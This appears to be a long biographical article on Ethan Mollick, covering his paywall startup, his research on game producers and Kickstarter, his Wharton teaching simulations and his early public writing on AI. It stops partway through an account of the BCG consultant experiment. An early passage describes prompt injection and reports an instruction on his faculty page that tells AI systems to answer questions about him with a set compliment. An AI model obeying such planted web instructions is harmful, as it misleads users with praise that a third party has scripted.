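# Ethan Mollick: His Career from MIT Sloan to Wharton and Public Writing on AI

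## Education, first company and doctorate, to 2010

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He studies entrepreneurship, innovation and education, and how AI affects all three. His faculty page also lists him as co-director of Wharton's Generative AI Labs. He is best known for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and his 2024 book, *Co-Intelligence*. Both of his graduate degrees are from MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and neither was in computer science.

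Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to a request. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on the brave new world of generative AI*, Mollick contrasted it with the older commercial use of AI, which was to forecast things like a firm's widget sales. Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given a request, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text until the answer is complete. Everything the model works from reaches it as text, so a stranger can put instructions in a web page and hope that a model will follow them. Mollick's faculty page contains such an instruction, which tells AI systems to answer questions about him with a set compliment. It is labelled a test and is not evidence of his standing.

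### eMeta and the paywall

Mollick grew up in Milwaukee and went to Harvard, where he studied science, technology and policy and graduated in 1997, according to Byrne's *MBA Professor Of The Year* (2024). He then worked briefly in consulting. *Ethan Mollick*, an author page from his MIT years on the publisher InformIT's site, lists the firm as Mercer Management Consulting. He and a college roommate then started eMeta, a software company in New York. The roommate handled the technology and Mollick handled sales.

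Mollick's startup, eMeta, began in 1998, before he finished his MBA in 2004 and his PhD in 2010. His own account also places the company before business school. Some online biographies wrongly place it after his graduate studies.

eMeta's main product, eRights, controlled what a visitor to a publisher's website could open. It kept track of customers and their subscriptions, checked who was asking for a page, and handled the billing. The New York Times adopted it in 2002. Information Today's *NYTimes.com Goes Live with eRights* (2002) lists what the paper sold through it, including archived articles, bundles of crosswords and the site's first paid streaming video. None of this came cheap. At the prices in Publishers Weekly's *eMeta Helps Find Publishing Sales Online* (2003), a publisher that wanted all three parts of the software paid $350,000. Pearson, McGraw-Hill and Reed Elsevier were customers.

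Mollick likes to say "We invented the paywall," and usually adds that he feels guilty about it. In the McKinsey interview, he credited the roommate with developing the first charge for access and said that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had both used the software for a while.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the Wall Street Journal had paying online readers before eMeta existed. The Journal opened its full website in April 1996 and introduced subscriptions that August, according to Nieman Lab's *The Wall Street Journal website — paywalled from the very beginning* (2016). Mollick was still at Harvard. The American Press Institute dates the charge, $50 a year, to January 1997, which is still before eMeta existed. The dates probably differ because the change was gradual, since Writers Write's *WSJ Interactive Reaches Paid Circulation of 150,000 Readers* describes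 free access ending in stages over the second half of 1996. The Journal may well have bought eMeta's software later, as Mollick says. eMeta was, however, early in selling ready-made paywall software to publishers that didn't want to build their own.

Sources differ on who founded the company. The Wall Street Transcript's *Jonathan Lewin* (2004) says that Lewin, then chief executive, founded eMeta in 1998, and does not mention a partner. Lewin was a Harvard graduate who also ran the technology side, so he is very probably the roommate. Mollick's publisher and Wharton both call him a co-founder. Business coverage often names only the chief executive, and there is no strong reason to doubt that Mollick was there at the start.

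In February 2006 Macrovision, a company best known for copy protection, agreed to buy eMeta. 4rfv's *Macrovision acquires eMeta Corporation* (2006) presents the deal as Macrovision's move from physical distribution into online sales. Ali, in *Macrovision Sells of eMeta Division To Atypon Systems*, put the price at about $35 million. Macrovision sold the business in November 2008 for an estimated $800,000, according to Peraza and Rasmussen's *Macrovision buying again?* (2009), which calls it "tremendously unprofitable". By the time of the first sale, Mollick already had his MBA and was working toward a doctorate.

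### MIT, the Media Lab and military games

Mollick told McKinsey that he had gone to business school because he and his partner had been making things up as they went along and he wanted to learn how to do it right. "I realized nobody really knew the answers," he says in Wharton Magazine's *Exposing the Myths of Startup Culture*, so he stayed on after his MBA for a PhD to help find some. In 2007 he won a dissertation fellowship from the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship.

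During these years he also worked with people at the MIT Media Lab who were interested in AI. Talking to the podcast host Kaihan Krippendorff, he mentioned Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and described himself as "the non technical person" in the group. He knew AI researchers long before ChatGPT, but his research from the period is about firms, founders and games, and the Media Lab work alone hardly makes him an AI researcher.

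According to his publisher's biography, Mollick also worked on DARWARS, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. DARWARS aimed to show that soldiers could learn by experience in online multiplayer games, at a time when remote training usually meant one person clicking through web pages. One of its games, *DARWARS Ambush!*, trained soldiers to run convoys, and Coleman reports in a book chapter on its design that the US Army and Marines used it heavily for five years. Wharton Interactive's *Ethan Mollick* likewise says that he worked with DARPA on game-based training. Neither biography explains what he did there, so it is unclear whether he worked on *Ambush!*.

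In an interview with Government Executive (2007), the project's manager, Ralph Chatham, described what he had learned from it. Training games still need trainers, and they work much better in organizations that encourage people to practice together. They don't automatically teach what their makers intend, and they are fairly cheap only until someone has to add the training. Anyone building games for a classroom, as Mollick later did at Wharton, runs into the same problems.

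Two of Mollick's publications from his student years were not part of his dissertation. "Establishing Moore's Law", a 2006 article in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, covers the history of the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He wrote *Changing the Game* (2008), on how businesses can use video games, with David Edery, another Sloan MBA. According to InformIT, Edery had managed a research project at MIT that combined video games with exercise, and had then gone to Microsoft. The American Library Association named the book one of the ten best business books of 2009.

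### The dissertation

MIT awarded Mollick his doctorate in February 2010. Ezra Zuckerman advised his thesis, *Essays on individuals and organizations* (Mollick, 2010). In all three of its essays, Mollick argues that scholars explain the success of firms by strategy, routines and resources and pay too little attention to the particular people inside them.

The second essay, "The Firm as a Potemkin Village", draws on qualitative research with founders in the computer game industry. It examines why individuals would set up a firm if they do most of the work that makes a game succeed. Mollick argues that a firm often exists for legitimacy and not only for performance. The third essay, "Not in Our Stars, But in Ourselves", follows more than 8,100 career spells and 167 new firms to examine whether a new venture's performance depends on its genealogy, roughly the earlier firms it descends from,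 or on the individuals themselves. He found significant effects of both.

### Producers, designers and companies

The first essay became his best-known early paper, which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2012. *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (Mollick, 2011), the manuscript version, gives the data and results in full.

Mollick asked how much of a product's success is due to the company and how much to the people who made it. Computer games suit the question because, like films, they have credits. He looked at two jobs, designer and producer. The designer, the "innovator" of the paper's title, invents the game and guides the team toward that vision. The producer, the "suit", is in this industry a project manager, responsible for the schedule, the budget and the team.

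He took the credits from MobyGames, a database that volunteers fill in and check, and the revenue from a research company that tracked US retail sales. He had both for 1,970 commercial PC games from 1994 to 2006. He kept only games whose producers and designers had worked on more than one title and with different colleagues, which left 854 games with 537 producers, 739 designers, 395 companies and a little over $4 billion in revenue.

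The restriction looks drastic, but the method depends on it. Suppose a producer spends a whole career at one studio with one designer, and their games sell well. Nobody can tell from the sales which of the three deserves the credit. Now suppose the producer moves to a second studio, works with new designers, and the games there also sell better than expected, while sales at the old studio slip back. That pattern points to the producer. If the old studio keeps selling well under new producers, the credit shifts toward the studio. One career proves little, but hundreds of overlapping careers allow a statistical model to estimate all the effects at once. For each game, the model has this form:

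log of revenue = known features of the game + company effect + average producer effect + average designer effect + remainder

The known features are team size, year, genre, the publisher's experience, and whether the game was a sequel or used a license such as a film. The model uses averages because many games had several producers or designers. The logarithm limits the influence of a few very large hits such as *The Sims*, which earned $260 million, compared with an average of $3.2 million per game. The model then estimates the variance of each kind of effect. Dividing each variance by the total gives that level's share of the differences in revenue that the known features don't explain.

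Producers accounted for 22.3% of the variance, companies for 21.3% and designers for 7.4%. The remaining 49% was not attributed to any of the three. (The manuscript's table gives 0.431 for this remainder, but that is the sum of all four variances.) Mollick had expected designers to matter more, and said so when game developers objected.

In *Why Producers Matter (Statistically) More than Designers*, an article for people in the game industry, Mollick (2011) converted the shares of variance into dollars. He wrote that the revenue of a game that would normally earn $30 million could change by as much as $7 million with the quality of the producers, by $2 million between the top and bottom designers, and by about $6.5 million with a different company. These figures don't follow from the model. They are almost exactly the result of multiplying $30 million by each share, a calculation that wrongly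 treats a share of variance as a percentage of revenue.

The model's estimates allow a better calculation. The average log revenue in the data is 6.08, which only makes sense as the base-ten logarithm of about $1.2 million. The variance among producers is 0.096, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 0.31. Adding 0.31 on a base-ten log scale means multiplying revenue by about two.

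| | Variance | Share | $30 million × share | Mollick's figure | The $30 million game, one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 0.096 | 22.3% | $6.7 million | up to $7 million | about $61 million |
| Designer | 0.032 | 7.4% | $2.2 million | $2 million | about $45 million |
| Company | 0.092 | 21.3% | $6.4 million | about $6.5 million | about $60 million |

These numbers are rough and apply to a game with one producer and one designer. Still, the popular version seems to have badly understated the finding. It also made designers look almost irrelevant, although a designer one standard deviation above average is associated with about 50% more revenue.

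Producers probably vary more than designers, but this is not certain. The producer estimate is solid, but the designer estimate is only marginally significant. The gap between them is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two are treated as independent, which is a little short of the usual threshold. In support of the ranking, Mollick found a similar pattern when he kept only people who had changed companies (24.1% for producers, 6.3% for designers, 15.5% for companies). When he dropped the controls for genre and publisher, which a company partly chooses for itself, the company share rose to 31%.

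A harder problem is how studios assign games. If they give their most promising projects to their most trusted producers, a producer's estimated effect will partly reflect the promise of the project. Mollick replies that designers, sometimes together with producers, usually come up with the ideas, which settles much of the staffing. He adds that a new employer knows less about the people it hires, so if selection were driving the results, they should have looked different for people who moved. This only partly answers the problem, because credits are public and a producer with a hit presumably gets offered better projects at the next studio too.

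The sample is also unusual. In *Who has a greater impact on a game's financial performance*, OToole (2012) told industry readers that it excluded people who always worked in the same team. The remaining producers had made 9.6 games on average, against 5.7 for all producers, although their games earned about the same. People also change jobs easily in the game industry, and starting a company there costs little, so the shares may not apply to a car maker.

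The study also can't show that designers are unimportant, as Mollick himself said after the complaints. It measures differences between people, so if all designers were equally brilliant, their share would be zero even though no game could be made without them. Among his guesses about the result are that the best and worst producers may differ more than the best and worst designers, and that producers matter because they decide which ideas get money and time and hold together the people who carry them out. The data don't show which explanation is right. Mollick has continued to use the finding, most recently to argue that managers matter when people work with AI.

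## Crowdfunding research and teaching games at Wharton, 2010 to 2022

After his doctorate, Mollick joined Wharton's management department. The speaker page for the GSummit 2014 conference lists him as the Edward B. and Shirley R. Shils Assistant Professor of Management. Wharton's biographies don't give a date for his later promotion to associate professor. His faculty page lists him as Schultze Distinguished Professor of Entrepreneurship from 2016 to 2019.

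His producer study had dealt with people working inside companies. At Wharton he focused more on who gets to start companies. The timing was good because Kickstarter had opened in 2009, and founders whom no bank or venture capitalist would fund could now ask the public for money.

### Who gets funded on Kickstarter

In reward-based crowdfunding, a founder describes a project online, sets a funding goal and a deadline, and promises backers a reward rather than shares. The reward may be the product itself, such as a watch, or something smaller, such as a credit in a film. Kickstarter collects the pledges only if the total reaches the goal. The founder then has the money before the product exists, and a budget and schedule drawn up before anyone knew much about making it.

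Little research on crowdfunding had been published when *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) described 48,526 US projects launched on Kickstarter by July 2012. Backers had pledged $237 million to them. Just under half reached their goals, although Kickstarter's own totals suggest that the data are missing some failed projects.

Projects tended to fail badly or succeed narrowly. The average failed project raised about 10% of its goal, and only 3% of failed projects raised even half. Among the successful ones, a quarter finished within 3% of the goal and half within about 10%. Mollick argues that backers can recognize a good project, and that early backers then bring in others. He thought it unlikely that founders were topping up their own campaigns. But friends and fans could also produce narrow wins by stepping in once a campaign gets close, so the pattern alone doesn't show that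 backers are good judges.

The better evidence comes from the 22,651 projects with goals of at least $5,000. Mollick estimated how signs of a founder's preparation were related to the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), holding constant the goal, category, campaign length and a few other factors. The odds were about 4.3 times as high for projects with a video and 2.7 times as high for those that posted an update within three days. They were more than 60% lower for projects with a common spelling mistake in the pitch. He concluded that amateur backers respond to signs of quality much as professional investors do.

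That seems right as a description of backers, but it is weaker as advice to founders. About 86% of these projects had a video, so the few without one probably had other problems too, and adding a video to a bad project wouldn't multiply its odds by four.

Personal networks mattered as well. For an otherwise average film project, the estimated chance of success was 9% if the founder had 10 Facebook friends, 20% with 100 and 40% with 1,000. Founders who didn't link an account did better than those who linked one with few friends. Mollick counted friends when he collected the data, not when the campaigns began, so some founders may have gained friends because they succeeded.

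Location still mattered, even though people could pledge from anywhere in the country. Nashville produced music projects, Los Angeles produced films, and San Francisco produced a lot of technology and games. Founders were also more likely to succeed in cities where more of the workforce had jobs in the arts, design and media. Mollick left the explanation to future research.

### Late deliveries and missing ones

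The article's best-known finding, that over 75% of projects delivered late, comes from a small subset of its 48,526 projects. To measure lateness, Mollick needed a promised delivery date, which Kickstarter required only for design and technology projects. He found 471 funded projects in those two categories that had promised delivery before July 2012. Research assistants checked what had become of each one and could establish a clear outcome for 381, less than 1% of the full dataset.

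Of these, 24.9% had delivered on time and 33% had not yet delivered, so roughly four in ten had delivered late. The famous figure therefore includes both late products and products that might never come. Among the 247 projects that had delivered goods, the average delay was only 1.3 months. Mollick reported a failure rate of 3.6%, counting three projects that had issued refunds and 11 that had apparently stopped answering their backers.

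Mollick partly offset the small sample by also checking 200 randomly chosen projects from other categories, including film, food and theater, and found that 23.4% were on time. A bigger limitation is that he stopped tracking deliveries in July 2012, when it was too early to say how many of the missing products would arrive.

A project that raised ten times its goal was about half as likely to have delivered by any given time as one that just reached its goal. This makes sense, since a founder who planned to make a hundred watches may suddenly owe people thousands. In interviews with CNNMoney, the creators of the 50 best-funded projects blamed delays on manufacturing, shipping, certification and the growth of the project itself.

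Kickstarter later invited Mollick to study how often projects failed to deliver at all, and this time he surveyed backers. AVC's *The Kickstarter Fulfillment Report*, a blog post by an investor in Kickstarter, puts the number surveyed at nearly 500,000. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015) uses answers from 47,188 of them and estimates that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. According to a reader's comment under the blog post, a project counted as a failure if backers no longer expected the reward or had received something other than what the creator promised.

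Backers can say whether a package came and whether it contained the right thing, which an outsider reading a project's web page often can't tell. But they usually don't know why a project failed, so the survey can't separate fraud from bad luck or incompetence. Some rewards may also have arrived after people gave up on them. About nine in ten of the people contacted are missing from the results. The true failure rate is lower than 9% if angry backers were more likely to answer, and higher if they had stopped reading anything from Kickstarter.

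Kickstarter also looks far more punctual in the survey than in the earlier article, with 65% of rewards arriving on time, according to AVC. But the survey figure counts rewards, so one popular project can account for thousands of them, and it relies on backers, who may not remember the promised date. The 2014 figure is probably the better guide to lateness among the projects it covers, because it compares actual dates. The survey is the better guide to outright failure, because it allowed more time and covered far more projects.

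The survey also gave backers little help in avoiding failures. Small projects failed more often, as did projects in some categories and, to a lesser extent, very large projects. The creator's gender, education and family status made no significant difference.

Many of the funded projects seem to have become businesses. In *After the Campaign*, Mollick and Kuppuswamy (2014) surveyed the creators of larger technology, product design and video game projects. Over 90% of the funded projects were still active at the end of 2013, and 32% reported yearly revenue above $100,000, compared with 11% before their campaigns. They had added an average of 2.2 employees each, though a few fast-growing firms account for much of that. The creators of only 158 of the 596 funded projects in the sample gave complete answers, and the 90% figure is probably too high because people whose companies have closed are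 presumably less likely to fill in a survey about them.

### Women founders and solo founders

Crowdfunding also let Mollick study founders whom conventional investors rarely back. Women founded about 40% of American businesses but, depending on the study, only 1% to 6% of those with venture capital. A common proposal to recruit more women as investors relies on homophily, people's tendency to favor others like themselves.

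Greenberg and Mollick (2015) tested the idea on Kickstarter in *Leaning In or Leaning On*. After allowing for pitch quality and project type, they found that women were more likely than men to reach their goals. This advantage was concentrated in technology, which had the fewest female backers. If women simply preferred to back women, the advantage should have been largest where there were many female backers.

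To find out why, they ran a laboratory experiment in which everyone judged the same real project, but some saw a woman's name as founder and others a man's. Women were generally less interested in technology projects, but those who believed that women were underrepresented in technology were more willing to support one with a female founder. The published version, *Activist Choice Homophily and the Crowdfunding of Female Founders* (2017), is named for this kind of deliberate support. The result implies that adding women to an investment firm may do little if none of them cares about underrepresentation.

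The experiment makes this explanation more convincing than the Kickstarter data could alone, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that women who launch technology projects in a mostly male field are unusually good at it.

Greenberg and Mollick also questioned the common advice that a startup needs a founding team. In *Sole Survivors*, a working paper that Mollick's faculty page summarizes, they studied crowdfunded companies with about $358 million in combined revenue. Companies with one founder survived longer than those with teams. They also earned more than companies with two founders and did about as well as those with larger teams.

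This is good evidence against refusing to fund solo founders on principle, but it doesn't show that a founder should get rid of a partner. People choose whether to start alone, and those who start alone may have simpler products or more of the necessary skills. A company that can begin with a Kickstarter campaign is also different from one that needs years of laboratory work.

In 2020 Mollick wrote about the subject for a general audience in *The Unicorn's Shadow*. A unicorn is a startup valued at $1 billion or more, and the book's stated aim, in its subtitle, is to combat "the dangerous myths" that hold back startups, founders and investors. It came out two years before ChatGPT, when Mollick was still publicly known mainly as an expert on startups.

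### Citations and research awards

Wharton's undated online-course biography calls Mollick's crowdfunding work "the most cited article in management published in the last five years". The article appeared in January 2014, so the claim could have been true only until about the start of 2019. Wharton's executive education page still included the sentence in August 2026, in a biography that also mentions his 2020 book.

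The article has had many readers. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed 875 citations in July 2025, counting only work in its database. The article's page on SSRN, a site where researchers share papers, shows 33,676 downloads. Wharton's claim may once have been true, but it can't be confirmed without comparable figures for other management articles of the time.

Mollick received a Kauffman Junior Faculty Fellowship in 2013 and an Emerging Scholar Award from a division of the Academy of Management in 2015. In 2019 he won an award for the best paper in the *Journal of Business Venturing*, which had published the crowdfunding article. The paper on women founders won the Academy's 2017 award for outstanding publication in organizational behavior, according to Greenberg's CV (2020).

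Mollick's faculty page appears to give the wrong date for one of his awards. It lists the 2024 ASQ Award for Scholarly Contribution, which *Administrative Science Quarterly* gives for an influential article published about five years earlier, but the journal gave its 2024 award to Andrew Carton for a paper on NASA. Mollick may have won in another year, most likely for his 2017 paper with Greenberg, which appeared in that journal.

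### The Startup Game

While studying founders, Mollick also built games in which students could practice being founders. These teaching simulations give students a role and a set of rules, and let them see the results of their decisions. His first well-known simulation at Wharton was The Startup Game (2014), for 20 to 86 players. Wharton Interactive's *Students live through the chaotic and exciting early days of a startup* describes it as a marketplace that fits into a single class session.

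At the start, each student becomes a founder, an investor or a key early employee. The founders have fictional companies that need money and staff. Everyone moves around the room as founders pitch to investors. Interested investors bargain with the founder over the company's value and the size of their stake. Founders also compete to hire employees, who can ask for salary, shares or both. A founder who sells a large stake for cash has less equity left to offer a good engineer.

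When play ends, the simulation scores the players on factors known to matter in startups, and the instructor leads a discussion of the teams' different strategies. One topic is "rich versus king", the choice between owning part of a more valuable company and keeping control of a smaller one.

Many business simulations run on a formula, and the students who work it out win. Mollick deliberately designed his game without one. "There is no underlying model with an optimal outcome," he explains on Wharton's page for the game. Students are supposed to learn by making sense of the confusion afterward, so the discussion is as important as the play. The manager of DARWARS had similarly found that military games still needed trainers.

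### Wharton Interactive and its games

Mollick designed several more games before he began building them with AI. These are the main ones that he credits to himself or to Wharton Interactive:

| Game | Year | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The Startup Game | 2014 | Funding, hiring and sharing ownership |
| ARC: Entrepreneurship | 2016 | Managing a new venture |
| ARC: Disruption | 2018 | Strategy, crisis management and teamwork |
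| The Breakthrough Game | 2018 | A scientific approach to innovation |
| The Entrepreneurship Game | 2022 | Managing a new venture |
| The Saturn Parable | 2022 | Crisis management |

The Breakthrough Game, which Mollick made with Justin Gary, is a card and board game for three to six people. The two alternate reality course (ARC) titles belong to a series called Looking Glass. Students experience an ARC as a story happening to them. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, illustrates the format with BlueSky Ventures, a 60-minute course that opens with a video call in which an investor pitch is going wrong. Players make choices and piece together what is happening from actors' performances, business data and documents. Mollick theorizes that people remember a lesson better when they have the satisfaction of working it out.

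Mollick founded Wharton Interactive, which develops teaching games, with Sarah Toms, who had worked with him on ARC: Disruption. She became its executive director and he its academic director. The Academy of Management's *Wharton Interactive* presents the group as an alternative to the case method, in which business students read about a manager's problem and discuss what they would do. Toms and Mollick wanted students to face such problems themselves.

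The Entrepreneurship Game runs over several sessions, up from the single class session of 2014, and each team plays the founders of one startup. Wharton Interactive's *Give students the experience of running a high growth startup* lists their tasks, which include persuading customers, running experiments, negotiating, hiring and managing the money. The game also covers running the company, while the Startup Game concentrates on the deals that get one going.

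It is unclear whether students learn more from these games. Wharton calls The Startup Game "proven effective" on its page but cites no study there, and makes a similar claim for The Entrepreneurship Game. No independent study appears to compare students who played these games with students who learned the same material from cases or lectures. *Alternate Reality Game Training for Leadership Education*, a 2016 conference paper by Leung, Ferguson and colleagues, deals with a closely related kind of game, but Mollick was one of its authors.

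Teachers seem to like the games. More than 20,000 students have played The Startup Game. Mollick won a silver award for MBA education from Reimagine Education in 2015, and a McGraw-Hill and Academy of Management award for innovation in teaching entrepreneurship in 2016. Neither the number of players nor the awards measure the skills students gained from the class.

### A game as an experiment

The Startup Game was also useful for research because thousands of people had played it with the same fictional companies, and it could assign their roles at random. Women and men start different kinds of companies in real life, so it is hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the founder or to the business, but in the game a woman and a man can receive the same startup.

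In *This is Not a Game*, Valentina Assenova and Mollick use data from 27,082 players in 259 organizations and report that investors valued identical startups 11% lower when the founder was a woman.

Because the game assigned roles and companies at random, worse companies can't explain the women's lower valuations. But the game didn't assign gender, so the men and women may have differed in other ways. If women asked for less or bargained differently, that would lower their valuations even if investors had no bias. The 11% gap is best understood as the combined result of how founders negotiated and how investors treated them. The players were also spending imaginary money.

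The summary of *This is Not a Game* also states that assigning 1% more women to the investor role lowered the gender gap in funding by 272%. A gap that shrinks by more than 100% has reversed, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a real investment firm. In *Tipping Points in Gender Representation*, a related working paper on the faculty page, Assenova and Mollick report that the gap was smallest when women's representation was at a middling level and grew when it was lower or higher. This supports a mixed group of investors, but not the idea that each additional woman narrows the gap.

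An experiment with real investors had a different result. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) sent investors emails from fictitious founders whose gender and race they assigned at random. Women received 9% more interested replies than men with identical projects. Because the founders were fictitious, differences in their behavior could not explain the gap.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Replying to an email takes an investor very little effort, while players of The Startup Game bargain over valuations face to face. Gornall and Strebulaev suggest that future research on bias should look at networks and in-person meetings, and the game provides the latter.

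## Public writing and teaching about AI, late 2022 to 2024

Mollick started One Useful Thing in November 2022, planning to discuss a different management paper in every post, according to OSV, an investment firm that interviewed him the following June. Within days OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OSV describes him as turning overnight from "an AI-skeptic to an AI-believer."

The change was probably less sudden than that. In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (2025), Mollick recalls writing about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, a few days before ChatGPT launched. He had also told his MBA students to see whether a GPT model could write an essay for his course. Recode's *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem* dates this to "a few weeks" before its own report in December 2022, so it very likely came before ChatGPT. The essays were reasonable, though not good enough for an A, and got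 past the plagiarism checker Turnitin. The assignment was mostly a gimmick at that point, but a month later he was redesigning his courses around the technology.

### Testing AI on his own job

On December 6, Mollick published *The Mechanical Professor*, a long post about how much of his own work ChatGPT could do. (The program was so new that he called it "OpenGPT".) He went through a professor's duties one at a time, showing his requests and the results.

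ChatGPT did best on the teaching tasks Mollick gave it. It produced a syllabus for a 12-session MBA course on entrepreneurship and added his own book to the readings when he asked. It also wrote a final assignment, revised it to require customer interviews, drafted part of a lecture, and explained a business planning chart as a rap. It did worse on research. The introduction it wrote for an academic article on crowdfunding had "nothing particularly wrong, but also nothing good", and it would not supply citations, though it could write code for his statistics software.

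Mollick concluded that ChatGPT was not nearly as good as a human professor at any task. He still predicted that AI would disrupt analytic and creative jobs that involve a lot of writing before repetitive and dangerous ones. That month, he told businesses in a *Harvard Business Review* article, later reprinted as *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI*, that the model had become useful for tasks from creating software to writing a wedding toast.

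Someone who has taught a course for 14 years can quickly tell whether a syllabus for it is any good, so this kind of test is more informative than it looks. But Mollick was the only judge, and he knew which work AI had produced. A few examples also can't show how often the same request would fail.

Mollick's verdict on research changed in November 2025, when he gave Google's Gemini 3 a folder of his old crowdfunding data and asked for an original paper. After a couple of vague requests for improvement, Gemini produced a 14-page paper with a new measure of how unusual each project was. He compared it to the work of a competent graduate student, with some weak statistics and some theorizing that went beyond the evidence.

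Most of his public writing on AI follows the pattern of that first post. He tries an ordinary task with AI and publishes his prompts and the results. He once gave himself 30 minutes to market a new teaching game from Wharton Interactive. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that, with a little prompting, AI produced a marketing strategy, an email campaign, a website, a social media campaign and a video with fake actors, which he thought would have taken a team a week. He also repeats old requests on new models. In *Change blindness* (2024), he compared pictures of an otter using wifi on a plane, made 21 months apart. He also gave models a challenge from a Stanisław Lem story, to write a six-line poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S, and only Claude 3.5 succeeded.

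Mollick wants readers to try AI themselves. As a rule of thumb, he says people need about ten hours with one of the best available models to understand what it can do for them. In March 2024, Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Mollick's estimate that less than 5% of the people in the groups Mollick spoke to had put in the time.

Mollick's ten-hour advice is based on experience, not research. He told McKinsey that he knew nobody who had used the technology for five or ten hours and then lost interest, but he acknowledged the selection problem, since people who find a chatbot useless tend to stop well before the tenth hour.

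The newsletter had more than 50,000 subscribers by June 2023, according to OSV, and 175,000 by September 2024, according to TIME's *Ethan Mollick* (2024). Mollick says in *Welcome to One Useful Thing* that he writes every post himself and asks AI for feedback only after he has a complete draft.

### Requiring AI in class

In January 2023, when many schools were trying to keep ChatGPT out, Mollick announced in *All my classes suddenly became AI* that he would build it into the three classes he was teaching that spring. The first was his long-running course on starting a company. The second, "Specialization is for Insects", gave students brief experience of skills such as 3D printing and building an app. The third consisted entirely of games and simulations. Mollick saw it as another possible model for teaching after ChatGPT, because AI still couldn't take the students' place in a realistic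 team simulation.

According to NPR's *'Everybody is cheating'* (2023), Mollick called using AI an "emerging skill" in his syllabus policy. He warned students that AI could be wrong, told them to check its answers against other sources, and held them responsible for any errors or omissions. They also had to say when and how they had used it, and failing to do so broke the academic honesty rules. Mollick asked for their prompts too and, by May, a paragraph reflecting on them.

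He was realistic about the alternative. "I probably couldn't have stopped them even if I didn't require it," he told NPR.

Mollick's February report, *My class required AI. Here's what I've learned so far*, describes three classes that had the same AI policy but used AI to different degrees. One used it extensively, another required it for some assignments and made it optional for others, and in the third he only suggested using it. News coverage was less precise and gave the impression that he required AI in all of them, and he later told McKinsey the same.

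That report also describes an assignment in which he told students to "cheat". They had to get AI to write a five-paragraph essay on something from the course, using at least five prompts, and then reflect on how it had done. Nearly everyone began by pasting in the assignment, which usually produced what Mollick considered a C- essay. After that the students went three ways:

| Approach | What students did | Result |
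|---|---|---|
| Minor variations | Reworded the request and left the rest to the AI | Mediocre essays that students often found vapid |
| More restrictions | Added course concepts, an audience and a style to one long prompt | Better essays, but uneven and hard to control |
| Co-editing | Corrected particular paragraphs, asked for new examples and swapped sections | The best essays |

Co-editing has a teaching advantage because students must know a theory to correct the AI's account of it. Mollick didn't assign the approaches, however, so co-editing may have attracted the students who knew the material best, and the better essays can't all be credited to the method.

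He reported that students checked facts carefully and often found invented stories and citations. He also said class projects were much better than in earlier years. Students raised their hands less, and one told him it was easier to ask ChatGPT later than to admit confusion in front of everyone. Mollick called these observations "qualitative impressions" and hoped to follow them with research. He had no comparison class, so the report is useful mainly as an early description of how students used the tool.

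The clearest effect was that Mollick demanded more work. He now required a product demonstration within six weeks, which had once been rare. By late May he wanted working software from people who couldn't program, along with a website and interviews with "50 fake people and ten real people". Interviewing fake customers played by a model was presumably good practice, but it can't show that anyone will pay for the product.

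Mollick discussed these classes in the McKinsey Global Institute interview, published on May 31, 2023. The host said Mollick had recently told him he was betting his "entire career" on generative AI. Mollick himself said he was betting it "to some degree", but that it was "a lightweight bet" because he had tenure and would still have a job if he was wrong.

### Teaching papers with Lilach Mollick

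Mollick wrote three papers on AI in education within about a year with Lilach Mollick, who now co-directs Wharton Generative AI Labs with him. The exercise in which students correct an AI's essay came from one of these papers. Another, *Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms*, describes five strategies for teachers that work but take a lot of preparation, such as frequent low-stakes tests and several explanations of the same idea, and provides prompts for producing the material.

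The best known, *Assigning AI*, is for students. Its abstract on Mollick's faculty page names seven roles that a chatbot can take:

| Role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Tutor | Explains a topic directly |
| Coach | Prompts students to reflect on their own learning |
| Mentor | Gives feedback on their work |
| Teammate | Offers a group other points of view |
| Tool | Helps finish a task |
| Simulator | Sets up a situation in which to practice |
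| Student | Receives an explanation, so that the person giving it finds the gaps |

Each role comes with a prompt and a discussion of its risks. For instance, a student may accept a tutor's false explanation or rely on the tool instead of thinking. The remedy in every case is for the student to remain the "human in the loop" who checks the output.

These papers are manuals. The strategies in the second one are supported by evidence, but that evidence comes from teachers using them without AI, and a bad AI-written quiz could remove the benefit. The papers were still timely because Mollick thought conventional assignments were obsolete. He said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Does AI Impact Education* that "homework is over" because a well-prompted AI could do nearly any of it.

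### The jagged frontier

Much stronger evidence about AI at work came from an experiment with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Mollick was one of nine authors, three of them from BCG, although the experiment is often associated with him. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School was the first author, and Edward McFowland III, also of Harvard, was the second.

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Everyone first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

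One set of 18 tasks resembled ordinary consulting work that GPT-4 could do. Compared with the control group, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks on average, finished them 25.1% faster, and produced work that was more than 40% better in quality.

The researchers had chosen another task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, although it looked about as hard as the rest. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without AI.

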